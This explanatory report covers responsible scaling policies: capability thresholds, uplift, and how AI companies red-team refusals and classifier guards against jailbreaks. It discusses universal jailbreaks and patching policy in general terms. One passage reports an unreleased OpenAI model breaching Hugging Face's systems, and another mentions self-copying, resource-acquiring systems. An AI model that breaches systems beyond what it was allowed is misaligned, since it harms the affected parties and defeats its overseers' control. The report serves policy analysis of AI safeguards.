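# Responsible scaling policies and the robustness of AI safeguards under red-teaming

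## What is a responsible scaling policy?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's public commitment to protect a model more strongly the more harm it could help someone do, and to hold the model back if the company cannot provide that protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy under that name in September 2023. Other developers' versions include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The general term for these policies is "frontier safety framework", where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day.

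### If a model can do X

A responsible scaling policy is, at its core, a conditional promise. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or further development until they are ready.

METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It used an example much like this one, in which a model can help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build such a weapon already, but few people have that expertise. A model that could coach a beginner through the work, as a human expert would, might greatly increase the number of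 people able to build one.

A company with an if-then commitment tests for this ability. If the model lacks it, ordinary precautions are enough. Otherwise, the company must prevent users from getting that help and prevent anyone from stealing the model. Under METR's version, a company that could not prevent the misuse should not deploy the model even to its own staff, and a company that could not prevent the theft should stop developing models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

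Protecting every model as if it were dangerous would be simpler, but it would make models less useful. The biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is also useful in medical research, and the easy way to stop a model from ever helping with weapons is to have it refuse nearly everything. No one knows in advance when a model will become dangerous, either. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the general improvement of AI is predictable but the arrival of any specific skill is not. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously sprout a rocket booster.

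The conditional form also has political appeal, as METR openly acknowledged. People who expect an AI catastrophe soon can support the promise because they expect it to restrict developers, while people who think it far too early to worry can support it because they expect it to require little beyond some testing.

The same example shows its weak points. Someone has to find out whether the model can really coach a beginner, and METR conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms. The protection also has to work. The Carnegie Endowment primer called reliable refusal of harmful requests an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular time, and Amodei told the summit that meeting Anthropic's own standard would take research breakthroughs. Most of the difficulty with these policies arises because a company can promise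 Y before anyone knows how to do Y.

### From one policy to a dozen

METR credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its policy into effect on 19 September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for advice. METR publicly explained the concept a week later. It wanted a good policy to name the dangerous abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that would catch them early and the company's response if they appeared before the protections were ready. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the company was following its policy.

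Anthropic organised its responsible scaling policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its models of the time at level 2. Level 3, or ASL-3, was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, including any that could coach a beginner through it. Anthropic had in mind catastrophes with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

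OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below with protections in place.

Governments then took up the idea. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

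That number slightly overstates how widely the idea has been adopted. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu, are missing from METR's list. A published framework also does not necessarily contain an if-then promise. METR found defined capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a deployment in nine, and both in only eight.

RSPs began as voluntary commitments, which few of their supporters thought sufficient. METR did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), welcomed the Seoul commitments and added that regulation would have to accompany them. Some regulation has followed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply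 with a framework, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers based on what models can do. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both, drawing on METR's original proposal.

Companies keep revising these policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy comprehensively in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

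### The vocabulary

The X in the promise is a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger protection. Anthropic and OpenAI worded their biological thresholds almost alike in the versions METR compared. Anthropic's concerned significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's concerned meaningful help to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

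A company can act before it is certain that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. While evaluations were still running, the company tightened security around the model and paused any work on it that did not meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

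Help of this kind counts only if it provides *uplift*, meaning that it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that recites a textbook gives a beginner no uplift, because the表 textbook is already in the library. The comparison is difficult because the other tools keep improving. OpenAI fixed its baseline at the tools available in 2021. In 2023, Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks but not with other companies' language models, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the choice of baseline as unsettled in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. A fixed baseline may put careful developers at a disadvantage while others press on, but a moving baseline lets risk rise gradually, because each company compares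 its models with tools that have already increased the risk.

A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a dangerous capability from being misused. The most familiar is *refusal*, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests. A *classifier guard* is a separate system that reads the user's messages, the model's answers or the model's internal activity, and blocks exchanges it judges harmful. It can catch harmful exchanges that the model's own training fails to prevent. Monitoring and limits on access are also safeguards. For example, Anthropic's first policy allowed for giving only vetted researchers access to biology capabilities that were valuable for cancer research but hard to separate from dangerous ones.

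A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few harmful requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for most harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying here because the beginner needs advice throughout a long project, and someone with only a narrow jailbreak would get one answer and be stuck again at the next step.

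Finally, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the weapon-capable model, it would have to show that releasing the model to the public is acceptable, using evidence about what the model can do, who might try to exploit it and how often the safeguards fail. The practice is new among AI developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's newly introduced processes.

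### Two kinds of red-teaming

Red-teaming is testing in which people act as adversaries. In this field, the word refers to two different exercises, and readers who confuse them can easily misread a company's safety report.

*Capability red-teaming* tests what a model could do for a malicious user if safeguards did not stop it. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes the ideal experiment. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. Some would have the model's help, and the rest would have only resources such as search engines and textbooks. The difference in success between the two groups would be the uplift. Nobody can run this experiment, since it involves making the weapon, so testers use substitutes such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, far more cheaply, written questions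 about biology.

Refusals can distort such a test, because a model that declines to answer a question may produce the same result as one that lacks the knowledge to answer it. Anthropic warned of these false negatives in its 2023 policy and defined the ASL-3 threshold by a model's underlying knowledge, whether or not the model would refuse to share it. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove its refusal training for less than 1% of the total training cost.

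*Safeguard red-teaming* tests whether skilled people or programs can get past a model's safeguards. The testers try to get forbidden help from the model while its refusals, classifiers and monitoring are switched on, as they would be for a paying customer.

In the biological example, capability red-teaming tests whether the model needs safeguards, and safeguard red-teaming tests whether those safeguards work. Suppose Model A can provide no more information about weapons than a textbook, and anyone can bypass its refusals in a few minutes. Capability testers would clear it, and its weak safeguards would matter little for bioweapons because it has little dangerous information to reveal. Now suppose Model B could guide the beginner from start to finish, but no tester has bypassed its safeguards. Capability testers would flag it as dangerous, but releasing it might be reasonable for as long as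 the safeguards hold.

A model that passes a test for dangerous knowledge may still fail a test of its safeguards, and vice versa. If a company reports only that attackers failed, it has not shown what they would have obtained had they succeeded. Reporting only that the model lacks dangerous knowledge leaves open whether its refusals work, which will start to matter once a later model acquires that knowledge.

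Amodei said in 2023 that an ASL-3 model is by definition capable of giving dangerous help, but that the deployed version must never give it, even to world experts working alongside AI engineers. OpenAI's first framework rated capabilities and safeguards on a single scale, running the same evaluations on versions of the model with and without protections. One drawback of a single scale is that a model with little dangerous knowledge and a model with a lot of it but strong safeguards can both be rated "medium". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company later separated the two assessments. A Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the design and effectiveness of the protections.

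### Misuse, theft and misbehavior

The beginner in the example is a user who reaches the model through the company's website or programming interface, with the company's safeguards in between. This is misuse, the problem that refusals and classifier guards address.

Even safeguards that no user could beat would offer little protection if someone stole the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the company's classifiers, and can train the refusals away. The policies therefore set separate requirements for computer security. A company that publishes its weights gives up the same protections. Anthropic observed in 2023 that it might be difficult or impossible for an ASL-3 model to pass safeguard red-teaming if its weights were published.

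A model can also do harm without any malicious person involved. METR's second example in 2023 was a system able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. This worry became less speculative in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A filter on users' questions about pathogens would not have prevented that breach. Developers deal with this kind of danger by isolating models during training, monitoring them and trying to train them to behave well.

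The rest of this report covers misuse by users. It discusses theft of the model and misbehavior by the model only where they affect how much protection safeguards against user misuse provide.

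## When does a dangerous capability trigger stronger safeguards?

A developer strengthens a model's safeguards when it concludes that the model has reached a capability threshold, or when it cannot show that the model falls short of one. Tests of dangerous capabilities often give unclear results, so how a policy handles uncertainty can matter as much as how it words its thresholds.

### The thresholds as written

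Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It labels them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

CB-1 covers kinds of chemical and biological weapons that already exist. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, it applies to a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as the beginner in the earlier example, to create or obtain these weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

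CB-2 covers novel weapons and a much stronger group of attackers. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic's footnotes fill in the terms:

- The attackers are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top universities.
- The weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.
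- With the model, the team could do everything from design to deployment. Without it, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic has changed both definitions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the lower threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons and did not mention catastrophic damage. The higher threshold covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", and a model could meet it by greatly speeding up their existing work. Under the current wording, speed alone is not enough, because the model has to stand in for a rare kind of expert. But help to a private team now counts, not just help to a state program, so it is hard to say whether the threshold is now harder or easier to meet. Anthropic last revised the novel-weapons threshold in May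 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for each kind of danger. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

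OpenAI's High threshold closely resembles Anthropic's CB-1. Critical and CB-2 are less alike, since Critical concerns a model that makes an expert more dangerous, while CB-2 concerns a model that lets a team do without an expert.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

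Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyberattacks among the abilities to investigate, and version 3.4 sets no cyber threshold. The same hacking ability could therefore trigger a formal requirement at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, although Anthropic can add safeguards its policy does not require.

OpenAI's definitions may change when it rewrites its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the rewrite to Astra's approach to the Critical cyber threshold.

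### From threat model to decision

The procedure for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is clearest in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic first checked whether a model differed enough from its predecessors to need full testing. It did if it represented a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms, or if six months' worth of other improvements had accumulated.

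Testers need a *threat model*, an account of who might cause the harm, by what route, and which missing abilities currently hold them back. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted for *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described making biological weapons as prone to failure, often with one or more steps that stop people. They thought most of the danger from AI would come from prolonged help over repeated exchanges. Testing whether a model can work out why the last attempt failed is therefore more informative than testing whether it can recite facts.

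Anthropic then tested versions of the model without the safety training that could hide an ability, since an attacker might find a jailbreak or steal the model. Testers also had to explain their results and check that a low score reflected the model's limits rather than a badly designed test.

Even without refusals, a model may perform below its best if the tester is unskilled. Developers call drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. Anthropic required its testers to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as further training, software tools and expert prompting. When it reviewed the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk low that it had badly underestimated its models.

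The first policy called for tests that would leave a sixfold buffer between a model judged safe and a dangerous one. The same review found that Anthropic had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. By version 2.2, the policy called only for informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of tests.

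All this evidence went into a report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the final decision. Before going ahead with a release, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, but they did not need their approval. The same two people decide under version 3.4, but the board and the trust must now also approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

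OpenAI makes the decision in stages. In its November 2026 account, it describes safety reviews before employees can use a research model and again before outside customers can. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

If a company decides that a model has reached the threshold, it must put the matching safeguards in place and judge whether they are robust enough. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic also had to check that the model had not reached the next higher threshold.

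### Who has to prove what

Suppose the testers do all this and still cannot agree on whether the model could coach the beginner through the whole project, but think there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that it could. A company that adds safeguards only after establishing that a model is dangerous would not add any.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden of proof on the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach the capability threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

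The burden of proof has a large effect on a company's incentive to test well. If a company must add safeguards only after its model is shown to be dangerous, it benefits from weak tests, because it can proceed when they find nothing. That benefit disappears if the company must show that the model is safe, since a vague result or a poorly elicited score fails to do so and the company has to install the safeguards anyway.

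The rule will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that does not need them, and those safeguards will block some harmless biology requests. The rule also works only if the required safeguards exist. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, but warned that the protections it had envisaged for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Under a strict rule-out requirement, uncertainty about whether a model had reached those levels could force a company to stop.

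Version 3.4 has no such default. Anthropic must discuss in its periodic Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. For the automation of AI research, it considers the threshold met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so the threshold again depends on evidence of danger. This makes little practical difference at CB-1 for now, because Anthropic has separately said it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It could matter a good deal at a threshold where safeguards are not already in place.

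### Claude Opus 4

In the first major application of the rule-out logic, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had not found that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out.

Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold that the ordinary ASL-2 protections were sufficient, but it noticed some improvement on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. After that release, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need for them. It wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice in running them.

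Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several of these substitute tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Experts who probed it found its behavior more concerning, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. This evidence did not establish that a beginner could use Opus 4 to make a weapon, but it meant that Anthropic could no longer make the argument it had made for 3.7 Sonnet, so ASL-3 applied. The company ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up.

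The rule did not trigger stronger safeguards for every new model. Anthropic found more modest improvements in Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, and they did not approach the level of concern.

Anthropic presented its decision on Opus 4 as provisional. It was still testing and said it might return to ASL-2 if the stronger protections proved unnecessary. The precaution has since become standing policy, because version 3.4 commits the company to protections at least as strong.

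This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act without being certain, but weaker evidence about what it will do when that requires a serious sacrifice. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance, so it could follow its rule without withholding the model. The threshold that triggered the safeguards also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the new classifiers at first blocked only help with biological ones.

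### The triggers since then

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same approach to the cybersecurity capability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

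| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN threshold for ASL-3 | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Precautionary |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 and CB-2 | At CB-1, not at CB-2 |

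On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had only preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. After further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed the model met the threshold when given suitable tools and access. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company limited who could use the model's full cyber abilities.

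The clearest finding came in cybersecurity, probably because testers can give a model a copy of real software and see whether it produces a working exploit. For biological weapons, they have only substitutes for such a direct test.

The same problem affects the finding on Claude Opus 5.5. Placing a model below CB-2 means claiming that a well-funded team using it would still need to recruit a rare specialist. Testers can gather evidence for that claim from experts and substitute tasks, but they cannot test it directly.

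### What a laboratory trial could and could not measure

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial that is the closest anyone has come to directly testing whether AI helps beginners. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The primary endpoint, meaning the main outcome the researchers chose in advance, was completion of the core tasks.

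In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. This appears reassuring, because the models of the time did not turn many novices into competent virologists.

But these percentages correspond to only four successes in one group and five in the other, among 153 participants divided almost evenly. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

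The trial also measured substitute tasks in a laboratory. Someone who wanted to cause harm might be more persistent than a volunteer, or better at getting useful answers from a model. They would also have to obtain materials, avoid detection and deploy the result, and such a trial can't include any of these steps.

The participants used mid-2025 models, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared. A null result for those models cannot show that Claude Opus 5.5, released more than a year later, would give novices no more help. Anthropic had the same problem with an extensive wet-lab trial it supported. It described the results as ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

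Anthropic's models now pass most of the written biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that a model's risk is low. But high scores don't show that the risk is high either, because a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to guide a novice through it. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

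Even the results of a large, up-to-date trial would need interpretation, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a number for how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". If a trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 6% to 9%, reasonable people could disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

### Vague thresholds, judged by the developer

Critics can fairly object that these thresholds are too vague and that the wrong people apply them. The same company decides what counts as significant help, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results, and benefits commercially if it concludes that the model can be sold.

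Small differences in wording can change whether a model meets a threshold. Anthropic described help to "create/obtain *and* deploy" weapons in version 2.2 of its policy, but help in "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying" them in its report on Opus 4 the same month. A model that could help only with production would meet the report's threshold but arguably not the policy's.

Anthropic has largely conceded that capability thresholds are vague. When it introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, which it attributed to the immature science of evaluation. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty made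 the case for action weak.

Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, it took the precautionary course and introduced the safeguards. It has also reorganized its policy around Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which it must set out its evidence and reasoning about the overall danger instead of relying on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

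Anthropic has acted as a precaution before, as it did with Opus 4. Its reports make the reasons for a decision easier to see, but the company still makes the decision, and its own experts assess the risks and draft each report. Version 3.4 requires outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A finding about biological weapons does not trigger that requirement, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review.

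Anthropic's early policy set more precise thresholds by relying on tests specified in advance, but the company dropped these tests in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. This argument has some merit, since a biology quiz written in 2023 would be a precise trigger but a poor one now that models pass most such tests. However, outsiders can check whether a model passed a specified test much more easily than whether a company's internal argument was convincing enough.

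By comparison, the threshold for automating AI research includes a number. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach double its expected pace, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Even so, Anthropic has had to clarify or revise this threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The measurements put Anthropic's models almost exactly at the company's early-warning threshold. METR estimated that the models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models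 had already crossed the threshold.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Anthropic is now considering another update to the policy, this time to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

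## How robust must the safeguards be?

Even when a model needs stronger safeguards, Anthropic has never required them to be unbeatable. Its 2023 policy required that expert testers try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Its later policies allow some attacks to succeed, as long as they are hard to develop and attackers can't rely on them for long. Anthropic has not put numbers on "hard" or "long", so a lot depends on how the company interprets those words.

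### Version 1: the experts must fail

Anthropic (2023) called its first requirement for ASL-3 models "Successfully pass red-teaming". World-class experts working with prompt engineers had to attack the deployed system thoroughly and fail to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic distinguished this from a promise merely to perform red-teaming. A promise only to test would let a company release its model whatever the testers found, but under version 1.0 of the policy a bad enough result would block the release.

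The model could pass even if the experts got some harmful information out of it. Their results counted against it only if the information was sophisticated, accurate, useful and detailed enough, and came often enough, to make a real difference to someone planning a catastrophe. A technique that kept producing expert advice would have counted, but one vague answer about a pathogen after a week of trying probably would not have.

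Anthropic expected at least "many dozens of hours" of testing in each subject area, by specialists in that threat rather than students or generalists. The areas had to include cybersecurity and extreme CBRN risks. If Anthropic offered customers other ways to use the model, such as training it further on their own data, the testers had to attack those too.

The number of hours set a minimum for testing effort but did little to specify how resistant the safeguards had to be. Specialists who get nowhere in 60 hours might still succeed in 600. Anthropic partly addressed this with a second rule requiring it to promptly fix any dangerous jailbreak it learned of later. Its example of "promptly" was half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If an attacker would need at least eight weeks of the model's help, Anthropic would have four weeks to patch. So even in the strictest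 version of the policy, Anthropic anticipated that testers would miss some jailbreaks.

### Version 2: seven criteria

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these instructions with a more general goal. Its safeguards had to make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic described the new requirements as less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes, so that it could change its methods as it learned more. To show that it had met this ASL-3 deployment standard, it had to satisfy seven criteria:

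1. Threat modeling. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the deployed model, and it had to keep revising the map. Otherwise it might build an excellent filter for the wrong danger.
2. Defense in depth. It had to build several layers of protection, each meant to catch attempts that got through the previous ones.
3. Red-teaming. Tests had to demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools.
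4. Rapid remediation. Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep the whole system from meaningfully helping an attacker. It could patch the weakness, for example, or alert the police.
5. Monitoring. It had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still within the accepted range, then check regularly. A company that picks the evidence afterwards can always find some that looks good.
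6. Trusted users. It had to set rules for who could have a version with weaker safeguards, and show that other controls would give equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments. It had to document how the model would meet the other criteria when customers used it through a partner company, whose safeguards might differ.

The red-teaming criterion is the closest to the old test, but looser. Under version 1.0 the experts had to fail, while under version 2.2 an attacker could succeed occasionally, because Anthropic had to rule out only *consistent* success by people with *realistic* resources.

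Anthropic explained in a footnote that it had set no number of hours and no pass-fail line because a sensible line would depend on how well it monitored the model and how fast it could respond to a jailbreak. This is reasonable, since a filter that leaks occasionally but is repaired within hours may protect people better than a stronger one that stays broken for months. But it also means that no single red-teaming result clearly counts as a failure, and Anthropic can answer almost any successful attack by pointing to its monitoring and patches.

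### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

Anthropic first had to apply this standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged several reasonable interpretations of "robust". Anthropic chose a fairly modest one, which was to identify the most likely and most obvious ways AI could help someone make and use a CBRN weapon, then put "significant obstacles" in that person's path.

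Anthropic considered two stricter readings of its policy and rejected both. One would have required it to guard against every route to harm, however unlikely, and the other would have required safeguards that were 100% effective against the threats it had identified. Anthropic argued that the policy's requirement to patch jailbreaks rapidly suggested that safeguards need not be perfect, since a company that expected no jailbreaks would have no reason to include it. It also said that it could not set a meaningful numerical target because nobody had solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons.

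The first argument is a convincing case against requiring perfect safeguards, but a standard short of perfection can still require more than significant obstacles. The policy's own criterion was that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help, and a significant obstacle may not make their success that unlikely.

Anthropic defended its interpretation by pointing out that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for the AI models of the day. It understood its commitment as a promise to end that situation. It also assumed that someone trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an occasional leak would not be enough.

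Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", and it thought most of them would also make the model's answers worse. It did not promise to withdraw the model if this forecast proved wrong, but said it would very likely notice and consider costly countermeasures. The figure still gives some idea of what the company considered good enough.

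Anthropic kept its evidence on third-party environments and the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders must largely trust its case on two of the seven criteria.

### Version 3: a strong argument, and no guarantee

In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it thinks every developer should do from what it promises to do itself, and it has kept them separate in version 3.4.

At CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably need to restrict what the model does, detect and act on misuse quickly, or both. The developer would also need a strong case that these measures are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

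Anthropic doesn't define "reliably" or "sustainably". On an ordinary reading, a jailbreak that works one time in fifty is not reliable, and one that stops working after a few days is not sustainable. A developer could therefore admit that people regularly jailbreak its model and still claim to meet the recommendation, provided no single jailbreak works well for long.

Anthropic expects to meet the CB-1 recommendation continuously, but says "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It makes a firmer promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifier guards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced with Opus 4.

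That gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but a floor based on an old system may offer little protection in a few years. A classifier that performs as well as the 2025 version against 2025 attacks could still do badly against newer ones in 2027. Anthropic has not said which attacks it would use for the comparison.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a framework built on flexibility and strong arguments has trust as its central principle, and called version 3.0 a plan of action with no commitments. This is a little unfair, since version 3.0 does make a promise about ASL-3 protections, but the criticism is right about the "strong argument", because nobody outside Anthropic has to agree that the argument is strong.

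Anthropic more or less agrees, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment might be very different from another's, and that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that until that happens, the new reports rely largely on self-reporting. It still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

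### Employees and trusted customers

The red-teaming requirement has never applied to everyone in the same way. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that a classifier would block, and safety testers may need to see what the model can do without the classifier.

In 2023 Anthropic planned to apply automated detection to its own staff as well as its customers, and to keep logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. It also planned to give a few vetted outsiders access to dangerous capabilities. Version 2.0 of its policy still required any system open to the public to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", it required access controls and monitoring instead.

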